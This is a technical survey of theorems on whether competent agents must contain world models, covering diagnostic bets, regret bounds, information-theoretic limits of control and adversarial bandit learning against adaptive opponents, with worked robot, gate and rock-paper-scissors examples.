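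The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal puts these sub-goals in order and can offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report it". Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The premise is that, for every composite goal up to some depth, the policy's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. This is worst-case competence over goals, with regret measured as a ratio, and the paper calls δ the failure rate.

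Suppose a gate in the robot's building opens on 30% of pushes, and a tester wants to find this number without looking inside the robot or at the gate. She gives the robot the following goal:

*Either turn left now, and then have the gate open at most k times in your next 50 pushes, or turn right now, and have it open more than k times.*

The robot can't influence how often the gate opens. It can only choose the likelier alternative with its first turn and then keep returning to the gate until it has made 50 pushes. The goal is diagnostic, meaning that the right first action depends on a particular fact about the environment. The table gives the chances for four values of k.

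| k | Left wins (at most k openings) | Right wins (more than k) | Regret of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.54 |

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to turn right at k = 14 and left at k = 15, because the other choice would exceed the regret it is allowed. The tester raises k until the robot switches at 15, then divides 15 by 50 to estimate a probability of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 could make either choice at 14 and 15, so it might switch at 14, 15 or 16. The tester would then estimate a probability between 0.28 and 0.32.

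In general, let X be the number of times the gate opens in n pushes, p the probability that it opens, and k* the value at which the robot switches. Turning right at k* − 1 and left at k* shows that

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

For a perfect policy the right-hand side is 1/2, so k* is a median of X. For δ = 0.1 it is 0.474. The proof then uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, by which X is at least t standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below it. Together the inequalities imply that t² can't exceed 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(np(1 − p)), so k*/n differs from p by at most

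√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with n pushes has depth 2n + 1, one sub-goal for the first turn and two for each push. For p = 0.3 the bound on the error is:

| Pushes | Depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 0.216 | 0.290 | 0.648 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

The bound is conservative. At depth 101 and δ = 0.1 it allows an error of 0.068, although the robot in the example had to switch at exactly the right place. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as depth grows, so even a policy that achieves only a tenth of the best success probability must contain an accurate model if it does so at great depth.

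Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives a complete table of transition probabilities. Any agent that meets the theorem's assumptions must therefore have a world model in the sense used here. Theorems in decision theory that fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices don't show this. *General agents contain world models* points out that these theorems can assign a model even to a policy that acts at random, so the assigned model isn't evidence of what the policy contains about the real environment.

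The recovered model can omit rare events. Suppose a trapdoor opens on average once in a thousand pushes. It stays shut for 500 pushes with probability 0.61, so a good policy bets on "no openings", and the tester concludes that it never opens. The tester can't tell from bets at this depth whether the policy has any information about the trapdoor. So even requiring competence on every goal can miss rare dangers if the goals are too short.

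### The choice of goals

The theorem also covers lookup tables. A table that stores the right first turn for each bet passes the test, and its entries determine the gate's probability, so the table contains the model. The theorem doesn't show whether a policy uses the model to plan.

Blockhead doesn't refute the theorem, because it has only one kind of goal, and a tester couldn't give it a goal about which of two events is more likely.

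Competence on *every* composite goal is a much stronger premise than the proof needs. The number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the proof uses only about n of them for each transition, where n is the number of times the agent tries the action. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so 100,000 goals are enough for a complete model when n is 50. A tester needs to pose only about six goals per transition, because she can find each switching point by repeatedly halving the range.

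The theorem's conclusion follows from competence on a short list of goals, which makes the theorem stronger in one way but its premise harder to apply to real systems. A delivery robot could handle every job anyone has given it and still do badly on bets about gates, and we could then conclude nothing about its internal structure from the proof. According to the paper, many other sets of goals would probably also work, and its experiment recovered accurate models from agents that failed some goals completely. A policy that contains a good model can also fail the premise because it plans badly, and the procedure may then miss the model.

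The other lesson comes from the paper's second theorem, which covers policies that are perfect on all goals concerning only the next step, such as "the lamp must be on after your next action". Such a policy only has to pick the best action for each goal. If two buttons each light the lamp with the same probability, pressing either one is perfect, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. The policy's choices can show that one button is at least as good as another, but any single probability could still have any value, so no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of it from the policy.

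Even the strictest worst-case requirement may not require a policy to contain a model if it covers the wrong class of goals. The theorem's longer goals do require a model because they make the policy compare different numbers of successes of the *same* action, and that comparison depends on the action's probability of success, not just its rank among other actions.

The paper also concludes that adapting to every shift requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than achieving every goal in a fixed one. In the hospital example, a doctor who never faces a shift can plan for any goal using the joint probabilities of infection and fever, without knowing which causes the other. The direction of causation matters once the doctor has to cope with the pill.

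### Coin tosses and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, but only if the failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because of the following policy.

When it receives one of the bets about the gate, the robot tosses a coin to decide between left and right. It then wanders at random until it has happened to push the gate 50 times. The goal has no deadline and every place in the building is reachable, so it finishes with probability 1. Let F be the probability that the gate opens at most k times. The robot wins with probability

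½F + ½(1 − F) = ½,

whatever F is. The best policy wins with probability max(F, 1 − F), which is at most 1, so the robot achieves at least half of the best success probability on every one of these bets. It does this without any information about the gate. The same trick gave a regret of one half in the two mazes that look identical from the inside. A policy that can't randomise has no such escape, which is why the original theorem works for any failure rate below 1.

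With a failure rate below one half, the policy has to lean the right way when one alternative is much likelier than the other. Cifuentes shows that it must choose the likelier one more than half the time if that alternative's probability exceeds

½ + δ / (2(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.556. In the gate example the policy must lean left at k = 15, where left wins with probability 0.569, but it may lean either way at k = 14, where right wins with probability 0.553. This makes the tester's estimate less precise. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.113 with 50 pushes and 0.029 with 500, compared with 0.068 and 0.022 for policies that don't randomise. As δ approaches one half, the threshold approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless.

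The coin-tossing robot defeats this proof, but it isn't competent in general. It would do badly at reaching a particular room by a direct route, because random wandering mostly fails at that goal. Cifuentes attributes the limit to the proof's reliance on goals with two alternatives. Bets with more alternatives might raise the limit, since a robot choosing at random among ten would win only a tenth of the time.

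Cifuentes also proves that the theorem holds when the policy can't see the environment's full state. Wentworth wanted any proof of his conjecture to allow for this, and the 2025 theorem doesn't. The extension is easy because wandering at random is an optimal way to complete the bets once the robot has made its first turn, so the robot doesn't need to see where it is. Even if every place in the building looked identical, the best policy would choose its first turn according to the gate's probability and then wander.

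This result is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to real states, and the robot may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every place looked the same, a perfect policy would need no information about the gate. Cifuentes leaves open what a tester could recover in that setting, and notes that the theorem might also fail if the robot had to finish quickly. A proof that applies to realistic hidden state would need goals that, unlike these, require finding one's way without seeing everything.

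The last of Cifuentes's results shortens the bets. The original goals are short to describe in words, but written out formally, the goal about 50 pushes lists every possible order of openings and failures, which is more than a quadrillion alternatives. The new goals have only two alternatives each, such as:

*Either turn left now, and then have the gate open on each of your next 10 pushes, or turn right now, and have it stay shut on each of your next s pushes.*

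The left alternative succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰ and the right one with probability 0.7ˢ. A perfect policy turns right when s is 33 and left when s is 34, so the tester can infer that p is between about 0.299 and 0.303. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, where n sets the length of the runs, whereas the original bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n at a fixed failure rate. Cifuentes proves this for policies that don't randomise. A version that tolerates errors again assumes a failure rate below one half, but here only to simplify the proof.

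The gain in precision depends on measuring regret as a ratio. In the example, both alternatives succeed about six times in a million. A policy that ignored the goal entirely would have a regret of 1 measured as a ratio, but only 0.000006 measured as a difference. Under a difference threshold of 0.01, the policy could fail every such bet and still pass. The original bets avoid this problem because one alternative always has a probability of at least one half, so the two measures of regret never differ by more than a factor of two.

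## Proofs that assume competence only on average

Few real systems could meet a regret bound on every possible bet. *General agents contain world models* therefore includes an experiment with agents that are competent only on average. The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which an action could lead to at most 5 states. Without that limit, reaching any given state would be too easy, because almost any policy would eventually get there.

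A random policy then explored the environment for between 500 and 10,000 steps. Each agent learned a model from one such walk and used it to plan, with ten agents for each of eleven walk lengths. The tester's procedure used bets on unbroken runs, the kind that Cifuentes later analysed, and its only data were the agents' choices.

At every depth and every walk length, the agents failed some goals completely. A small error in an agent's model is enough to cause this. Suppose a gate opens on 30% of pushes and an agent believes the figure is 33%. If it has to choose between 50 openings in a row and 150 failures in a row, it picks the openings. The failures are about 800 times as likely, so the agent's regret is 0.999. The worst-case theorem guarantees nothing about such an agent, because the theorem's error bound becomes infinite as the failure rate approaches 1.

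The procedure recovered good models anyway. The table shows the mean error in the recovered probabilities. (These seem to be averages over the transitions that can happen, since an average that included all the impossible ones would be much smaller.)

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
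| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For a given agent, deeper goals stop reducing the error at a depth of about 50 to 100, probably because the procedure recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times. If an action has five equally likely results, frequencies from 100 trials differ from the true probabilities by about 0.03 on average, close to the remaining error.

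For each agent, the experimenters also found the greatest goal depth at which its mean regret was at most 0.04. Agents that could handle deeper goals had more accurate models, and the mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth. The worst-case bound shrinks at the same rate.

The experiment shows that a tester can extract a model from an agent that often fails badly. It doesn't show that average competence requires a model, since the experimenters built one into every agent.

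### What a wrong bet costs

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that low average regret on such bets does require a model, whatever the agent's design. The proof starts from a formula for the cost of a wrong bet. Suppose one alternative succeeds with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, where m is the *margin*. A policy that picks the worse alternative with probability w has regret

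w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

In the earlier example with 50 pushes, betting on more than 13 openings wins with probability 0.672, a margin of 0.172 over one half, so a wrong bet has a regret of 0.51. A policy with regret of at most 0.05 on this bet can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time. When the threshold is 15, the margin is only 0.069, and the same regret bound allows wrong choices up to 21% of the time. A regret bound barely constrains how a policy bets when the alternatives are nearly equal.

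Let c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ) be the regret from choosing wrongly on a bet with margin γ. On any bet with at least that margin, the probability of a wrong choice is at most the regret divided by c(γ). This bound is linear in the regret, so it also holds when both sides are averaged over such bets, and no individual bet needs its own regret guarantee. The policy may also randomise.

Nayebi's first theorem uses the same fully observed setting as the worst-case theorem. The tester picks a state, an action, a next state and a threshold k between 0 and n, each uniformly at random, and offers the usual bet on whether the transition will happen at most k times in n attempts. The theorem assumes that the policy's average regret over these bets is at most d.

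To estimate a transition's probability, the tester adds up the policy's probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all values of k. She subtracts one half and divides by n. If the policy is perfect, the sum is the number of thresholds below the median. Wrong bets move the sum, but low regret limits how often the policy makes them when the margin is large. When the margin is small, the policy can bet either way, but this happens only for thresholds close to the expected number of successes. The mean error over all transitions is therefore at most

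√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + d / c(γ),

plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/n.

With a margin of 0.25, an average regret of 0.02 and 400 attempts, the first term is 0.087 and the second is 0.030, for a sum of 0.117. The remaining terms add less than 0.01. With 40,000 attempts, the sum is 0.039. Longer goals can't reduce the error to zero here, because a policy that bets wrongly on 2% of a transition's thresholds can shift the estimate by 0.02 however long the goals are. In the worst-case theorem, longer goals can reduce the error to zero for any failure rate below 1.

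The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the robot acts, but they aren't enough to answer every question about causes. Suppose a lamp lights half the time whether or not the robot presses a button. A hidden coin might decide whether the lamp lights, with the button doing nothing, or pressing the button might reverse the coin's result. If the robot didn't press and the lamp lit, pressing would have made no difference in the first case and would have kept the lamp dark in the second. Nayebi uses a similar example to prove that even perfect performance on all the bets doesn't determine the answers to such questions.

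### A constant policy that passes

The tester picks the next state at random, so in an environment with N states, the probability of the tested transition averages 1/N. A robot that always bets on "at most k" is wrong only at thresholds below the median, which are a small share of all thresholds when the transition is unlikely. Its average regret is therefore about 1/N. In an environment with 100 states, that is about 0.01, so the robot passes a test that allows 0.02 even though it ignores its observations.

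This doesn't contradict the theorem. The tester would conclude from the robot's bets that every transition has a probability of about zero, and her mean error would also be only about 0.01. But a mean error has to be well below 1/N before it shows that the policy contains much information.

Low enough regret on long enough goals meets this standard. Nayebi also gives a sharper bound that accounts for how many transitions are rare or impossible. Suppose each action in the 100-state environment has five equally likely results. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 0.001, the sharper bound on the mean error is about 0.0025, a quarter of the constant robot's mean error.

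### Bets on future observations

Cifuentes's goals refer to real states even when the robot can't see them. Nayebi also considers bets about what the robot will *observe*. Each test is a fixed sequence of actions and a set of results that count as "yes". For example, the robot might have to predict whether its bumper will touch a wall if it takes three steps forward. It reports its answer, which doesn't affect the environment, and then takes the steps. The regret is an average over both tests and histories.

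Here Nayebi adds explicit conditions on the distribution of tests. Some fixed share of the tests must have a margin of at least γ, because any policy has low regret if all the bets are close to coin tosses. Tests where "yes" is clearly right and tests where "no" is clearly right must also both have positive probability. This condition is meant to exclude cases like a robot in a hundred-metre corridor that is right nearly every time by always predicting "no wall".

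If the average regret is d and a share q of the tests have a margin of at least γ, the average probability of a wrong answer on those tests is at most d / (q × c(γ)). With an average regret of 0.02, a margin of 0.25 and q equal to one half, the bound is 6%. In Nayebi's view, whatever lets a policy answer so many of these tests correctly is a minimal predictive world model.

This is less than the world model of the earlier theorems, because the answers needn't determine any probabilities. Suppose a robot holds a sealed envelope that contains a red card with probability r and a blue card otherwise. Once it opens the envelope, it sees the same card at every step. If r is greater than one half, the best answer to every question about the card is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so the robot can answer perfectly without any information that distinguishes 0.6 from 0.9. Nayebi's proof uses an environment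 of this kind. Every push of the gate was a new trial, so the tester could ask about 15 openings in 50, but looking at the card again gives no new information.

Varying the alternative solves this problem. The robot now chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. This works like the varying price of the rain ticket in Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem. The tester offers K evenly spaced values of λ and takes the share of them at which the robot prefers the event as her estimate of its probability. The mean squared error is at most

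2d + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is 0.0425, or a typical error of about 0.2. The bound is loose because modest misjudgements cause little regret. A robot that believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.6 chooses wrongly only for lotteries between those values, which lowers its success probability by about 0.02 on average. A typical error of 0.05 requires an average regret of about 0.001.

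These estimates cover only the tests the tester poses. Nayebi shows that if the robot's predictions after each step depend linearly on a finite list of earlier predictions, threshold bets also determine how the correct predictions change with each action and observation. This is closer to a model of how the environment works.

Nayebi's last main theorem concerns memory. Suppose a robot saw either a red or a blue block on top of a stack yesterday, and today it faces the same blank wall either way. It is asked whether the top block will be red if it goes back and looks. If its memory is in the same state after both histories, it answers "red" with the same probability in both. Its chances of being wrong in the two cases then add up to 1, so they average one half. If the margin is at least γ, its average regret over the two cases is at least c(γ)/2, which is 1/3 when γ is 0.25.

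For example, if the tester draws pairs of histories that end in the same observation and the average regret is 0.02, the robot's memory can fail to distinguish histories that require opposite confident answers in at most 6% of draws. This requirement applies when the current observation isn't enough to determine the answer, a case Chapman's Blockhead avoided because it could always look at the stack again.

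A memory that stores the history word for word also passes, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot has compressed its experience into anything like a belief. Nayebi derives further results from the theorem. If the tests mix different "regimes" that change which answer is right, the memory must keep track of the regime, and Nayebi compares such variables to emotions. If the tests fall into separate blocks, the memory must hold the information each block requires, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. These results limit which histories a policy can treat as the same. A single undivided network could satisfy them, so they don't establish the separable parts that Wentworth asked for.

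### How much weight the diagnostic goals get

Nayebi averages regret over bets. Suppose instead that the average covers all of a delivery robot's tasks, of which 99% are deliveries and 1% are bets about gates, and that the robot stands still whenever someone offers it a bet. The bets contribute 0.01 to its average regret. If its average regret on deliveries is at most 0.01, its overall average stays below 0.02 even though it fails every diagnostic goal.

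This is the earlier d/m bound, with the diagnostic goals treated as a single block of probability m. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as m falls, assuming an overall average regret of 0.02, a margin of 0.25 and 400 attempts.

| Share of tasks that are diagnostic | Highest possible average regret on them | Bound on the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.117 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.147 |
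| 10% | 0.20 | 0.387 |
| 2% or less | 1 | none |

When 10% of the tasks are diagnostic, the bound is already almost useless, because a tester who guessed ½ for every transition would never be off by more than 0.5. To bring the bound back to 0.117 when only 1% of the tasks are diagnostic, the overall average regret would have to be at most 0.0002.

These theorems therefore depend mostly on the weight given to diagnostic goals. The worst-case theorem includes such goals automatically, however rarely they come up. An average-case theorem has to give them enough weight, and here a theorist chose the weight to make the proof work. A warehouse or a set of training data need not include bets on randomly chosen transitions.

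A defender can answer that ordinary tasks contain implicit bets. Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel by noon. It can try the gate, which opens 30% of the time, or take the long way round, which gets it there in time with a probability λ that depends on the address. This is one of Nayebi's threshold bets, with the long way round as the lottery. A robot that chooses well for addresses at all distances must contain a value close to the gate's 30%.

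How much of a model this requires depends on the addresses. If the long way round nearly always works, "never use the gate" is the best rule for any chance of the gate opening from zero to about 90%. Similarly, the training data for the taxi networks trained on efficient routes included almost no situations that would have exposed the networks' gaps. Average competence on ordinary tasks therefore requires a model only of the parts of the world where mistakes would substantially lower performance on those tasks.

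A developer who wants a policy to contain a fuller world model could add diagnostic goals to its training. *General agents contain world models* suggests looking for small sets of simple tasks sufficient to guarantee a world model, partly because such sets might be useful for training general agents.

### Competence on most tasks

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves a theorem about partial models that covers only "afforded" actions, which reliably do what the agent intends, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. The theorem doesn't show what information the policy contains about other actions.

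These proofs assume a limit on how often a policy fails, but not on how badly. For a task drawn at random from all tasks up to a certain depth, the probability that the policy's regret, measured as a difference, exceeds a threshold ζ is less than δ. By Markov's inequality, an average regret of 0.005 guarantees that at most 5% of tasks have regret above 0.1.

The tester offers the usual bet at every threshold. A perfect policy would switch sides once, but this one may give a few stray answers. The tester therefore chooses the single switching point that disagrees with as few answers as possible, so that the correct answers outvote the stray ones. The error has a typical scale of

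½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))),

and the probability of a much larger error falls exponentially. With ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 400 attempts, the typical scale is 0.028, and the probability that the error exceeds 0.048 is at most 0.0023.

This guarantee is much stronger than seems possible given the dilution argument, because Khetarpal and colleagues make an extra assumption. They assume that the policy is deterministic and that its probability of failing any given task is at most δ, independently of how it does on other tasks. But a deterministic policy in a fixed environment either exceeds the threshold on a given task or doesn't, so the assumption is effectively that failures are scattered among the tasks as if by chance. The robot that stands still whenever someone offers it a bet violates this assumption, because all its failures are on the same kind of task. Systems that rely on narrow heuristics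 are likely to fail in clusters like this.

The paper's experiments instead test whether partial models reduce the computation needed for planning. A language model predicted the results of moving three blocks on a simulated table. When the planner considered only afforded moves, it found a successful arrangement after 2.75 simulations on average. When it considered every move, it found none within its limit of four simulations.

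### What one optimal policy reveals

The theorems so far require competence on many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a policy that is optimal for the single goal of collecting as much reward as possible. Each state gives a fixed reward, and at least two states give different amounts. The average is over environments. Before seeing the policy, an observer considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely.

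With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that always take the same action in the same state. Suppose someone swaps the effects of two actions in one state. A policy that was optimal before the swap is still optimal afterwards if it swaps the two actions as well. It follows that each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, apart from ties, which have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the environment down to one of mⁿ equally likely groups, which provides exactly

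n log₂ m

bits of information. The result holds for rewards added up over a fixed period, for discounted rewards and for long-run averages.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy carries very little information about most of them. But no policy of this kind could carry more than 46 bits, since there are only 5²⁰ such policies.

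The figure measures what an observer learns, and a policy can carry this much information without being able to predict anything. Suppose the optimal policy is "always take the first action". Under the uniform distribution, this is true in only one environment in about 95 trillion, so learning it also provides 46 bits. But a robot that follows this rule contains no information that would predict where any action leads. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model had the same weakness.

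The figure also depends on the distribution over environments. The environment determines the optimal policy, so the policy carries as many bits as it takes, on average, to specify which policy is optimal. If turning left leads out of every maze in a class, the optimal policy is known in advance and carries zero bits. Harwood and colleagues show that the distribution needn't be uniform, but they still need one that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. Real environments don't fit this condition well, because "north" usually works in much the same way from one street to the next. The theorem also requires a perfect policy, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal one must carry.

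### Information about the present state

An older theorem measures control itself in bits. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it in 2000 in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. A controller reduces the entropy of a system when it makes the system's final state more predictable. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) writes the theorem as

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

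The left side is the entropy reduction achieved by a controller that can observe the system before it acts. ΔH_open is the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve, and I(X; C) is the number of bits of information the controller's state carries about the system's state. A controller that reduces entropy by three bits more than any blind controller can must therefore have at least three bits of information about the system.

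For example, suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of 16 lockers, eight on the north wall and eight on the south wall. One lever sends everything in the north lockers to the depot, and another does the same for the south lockers. A robot must get the parcel to the depot but can pull only one lever. The parcel's position initially has 4 bits of entropy. If the robot pulls a lever blindly, the parcel reaches the depot half the time and otherwise stays in one of eight lockers, which leaves 2.5 bits. If someone tells the robot which wall the parcel is on, the parcel always reaches the depot and no entropy is left.

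One bit of information has increased the reduction from 1.5 bits to 4. The theorem allows this because ΔH_open is the best blind reduction from *any* starting distribution. If the parcel is equally likely to be in any of the eight north lockers, pulling the north lever blindly removes 3 bits. The bound is then 3 + 1 = 4, which the robot exactly achieves. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains why the theorem needs this more generous benchmark. Once the robot has its bit, it acts on a narrower distribution than the original, where a blind action may work much better.

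The theorem therefore gives only a weak lower bound on how much information a successful controller must have. The robot reduced 16 possible positions to one, which is the kind of steering that Wentworth's conjecture describes, yet the theorem requires it to have only one bit of information. If a single lever emptied all the lockers, the theorem would not require the robot to have any.

It also applies to one action at a time. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak. That version adds up the information that the controller's action carries about the state at each step, but leaves out how earlier measurements influence later actions. As a result, it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound, and others may break it. A robot in a dark maze has to remember earlier measurements, so this gap matters for the conjecture.

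The parcel robot also has to know to pull the north lever, not the south one, when the parcel is on the north wall. That knowledge belongs in a world model, but Touchette and Lloyd don't count it in their theorem, because the levers are fixed and only the parcel's position varies. Harwood and colleagues do count it, because they average over environments that differ in how the levers work.

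## What an opponent that adapts demands

The levers in the parcel example work the same way whatever the robot does, and none of the theorems so far involve an opponent that tries to make the policy fail. Some opponents fix all their moves in advance, and a policy can treat them like any other unfamiliar environment. Others react to what the policy has already done. The most dangerous ones know the policy and can work out its next action before it acts. If "robustly" in Wentworth's conjecture means what Ruthenis's thermostat example suggests, a policy has to hold out against opponents like these.

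### Randomness instead of a model

The table gives the average score per round for three rock-paper-scissors policies over a long match, where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| Policy | Opponent plays at random | Opponent always plays rock | Opponent knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play paper | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Play whatever beats the opponent's last move | ½ | almost 1 | 0 |
| Play at random | ½ | ½ | ½ |

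In rock-paper-scissors, every policy scores ½ on average against a random player, so that score can't distinguish one policy from another. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a policy that remembers the opponent's last move and plays what beats it wins every round after the first. But an opponent who knows this policy beats it every round, and can do the same to any policy that doesn't randomise, however much it remembers and however well it models its opponents.

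The random player is safe against everyone, though it has no memory, model or plan. In this game, an opponent who knows the policy selects for unpredictability. Even a lookup table can be unpredictable for a while, since a stored list of a thousand random moves is safe for a thousand rounds against anyone who hasn't seen the list.

Playing randomly is safe, but the random player's regret against the rock player is ½ per round, because paper would have won every time. To do well against both kinds of opponent, a policy would have to learn to beat the rock player without becoming predictable to the other one. A very simple algorithm can do this, even though the task seems to call for a model of the opponent.

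### Learning without modelling the opponent

In a *bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to discover. In the adversarial version, an opponent sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every option in every round, and the player sees only the loss of the option it chose.

The Exp3 algorithm stores one weight per option. In its simplest form, it repeats three steps:

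1. Choose an option at random, with probability p proportional to its weight.
2. Divide the observed loss by p, and count the loss of every other option as zero.
3. Multiply the chosen option's weight by exp(−η × the result), where η is a small constant.

The division corrects for the losses the player doesn't see. If an option has a loss of 0.5 and the player chooses it a tenth of the time, the algorithm records 5 on those occasions and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.5. Otherwise, the method is the same as the gambler's method of weighting other bettors by their past losses.

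Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, bound Exp3's regret by √(7Tk ln k) after T rounds with k options. With three options and 100,000 rounds, this is about 0.015 per round. In rock-paper-scissors, Exp3 therefore scores at least 0.985 per round against a player who always plays rock. It scores at least 0.485 against any opponent, because at least one of the three fixed choices averages ½ or better against any sequence of moves.

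In this game, Exp3 stores three numbers, which record roughly how well each option has done. They don't predict how the opponent will respond, so they aren't a world model in the sense used here. Low regret against an opponent, in the usual online-learning sense, therefore doesn't require a world model.

### Opponents that remember

The usual sense of regret is a weak one, because it takes the moves that the opponent *actually made* as given. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the player's actual actions. The benchmark in ordinary regret is the total of

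fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

for the best fixed option y. Arora and colleagues point out that this is the loss of an impossible player, who secretly plays y while the opponent reacts to something else.

A player can exploit this benchmark. Suppose that whenever the player picks option 1, the opponent gives every option the maximum loss of 1 in the next round. A player who always picks option 1 then takes that loss in nearly every round. Any other option would have lost just as much in those rounds, so the player's regret is close to zero. Arora and colleagues describe such a player as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." If the player had always picked option 2, it might have lost nothing.

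They propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the player's expected loss with what the opponent would have charged someone who really had played y from the start:

E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Policy regret and ordinary regret are the same if the opponent ignores past actions, but no player can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent that can remember everything. To see why, suppose the player picks option y in the first round with probability p. The opponent gives every option a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, all options have a loss of 1 if the player's first choice was y, and 0 if it wasn't. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is about pT, while anyone who always plays some other option loses nothing. With ten options, at least one has a first-round probability of 0.1 or more. If the opponent uses that option as y, the player's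 policy regret is at least about 0.1 per round however long the game lasts, even though their ordinary regret is zero.

Neither randomising nor a model of the opponent would help, because the first choice settles the outcome before the player can learn the opponent's rule. As in the example of two doors with a pit behind one of them, a theorem that assumed success against every opponent would be vacuous.

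An opponent who knows how Exp3 works can also defeat it without setting such a trap. In each round, the opponent calculates the probability that Exp3 gives to each option and sets that option's loss equal to it. Exp3 keeps moving away from whichever option it favours and ends up choosing uniformly, so with ten options it loses about 0.1 per round. Always playing option 3, an even simpler policy than Exp3, would lose almost nothing, because the opponent's copy of Exp3 would give option 3 less and less probability, and that option's loss would fall towards zero.

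Guarantees become possible again if the opponent's memory is limited. For an opponent that reacts only to the last m actions, Arora and colleagues have the player repeat each chosen option for a block of τ rounds and give the bandit algorithm only the average loss over the block. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as if the player had always chosen that option, so most of the average reflects the loss that matters for policy regret. The algorithm learns more slowly because it gets only one piece of feedback per block. With a million rounds, ten options and an opponent that remembers one round, blocks of 18 rounds give a bound on policy regret of about 0.11 per round, compared with 0.013 for Exp3's ordinary regret. The per-round bound keeps shrinking as the game gets longer.

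In many real situations, outcomes depend only on the player's recent actions. A penalty for switching options, for example, depends only on the current action and the one before it. The player can then recover from mistakes, which is what made low regret possible for the robot that could climb out of the pit. The player who works in blocks still has no model of its opponent.

### A takeover that lasts until the patch

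In these games the player chooses from a short, fixed list of options, one of which always does reasonably well. Competence against an adaptive opponent is stronger evidence of internal structure when the opponent can remove the options that work.

Flint's example, in the discussion under Wentworth's post, is a computer with a prepared exploit and no planner. It could take over other machines only until somebody patched the flaw. A virus that makes a whole population cough is similar, because immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines. A routine with ten stored exploits would work only until all ten flaws were patched.

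Ruthenis argued more generally that to control a distant target, a system has to predict how the rest of the world will affect that target and counteract those effects in advance. A system that often faces new attacks can't rely on stored responses, so it needs a general method for deriving solutions to new problems from what it knows about the world. He added that if the target is well shielded from the world, simple heuristics can deal with the few influences that get through.

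The same discussion contains two awkward cases for the theorem. A nuclear bomb reliably rearranges its surroundings whatever anyone does, because almost nothing can withstand that much energy. It does the same thing everywhere, so one reader suggested limiting the theorem to systems whose actions depend on the starting situation. The harder case is an evolving virus, which can keep ahead of immune systems for a very long time, although no virus models anything and natural selection involves at most very short-sighted planning.

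Another comment illustrates this with a computer that sends out simple robots with fixed routines and each day makes more copies of the ones that collected the most of some resource. If an opponent blocks one routine, a different one takes over. The system adapts, but it is hard to say which part of it contains a model or makes a plan. The comment then speeds up the adaptation by training a predictor on video from the robots and searching for routines that the predictor rates highly. This version has an obvious world model and search, which appeared because the system had to adapt faster. On this account, an opponent who takes a year to respond demands much less than one who responds within an hour.

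### Questions that nobody listed in advance

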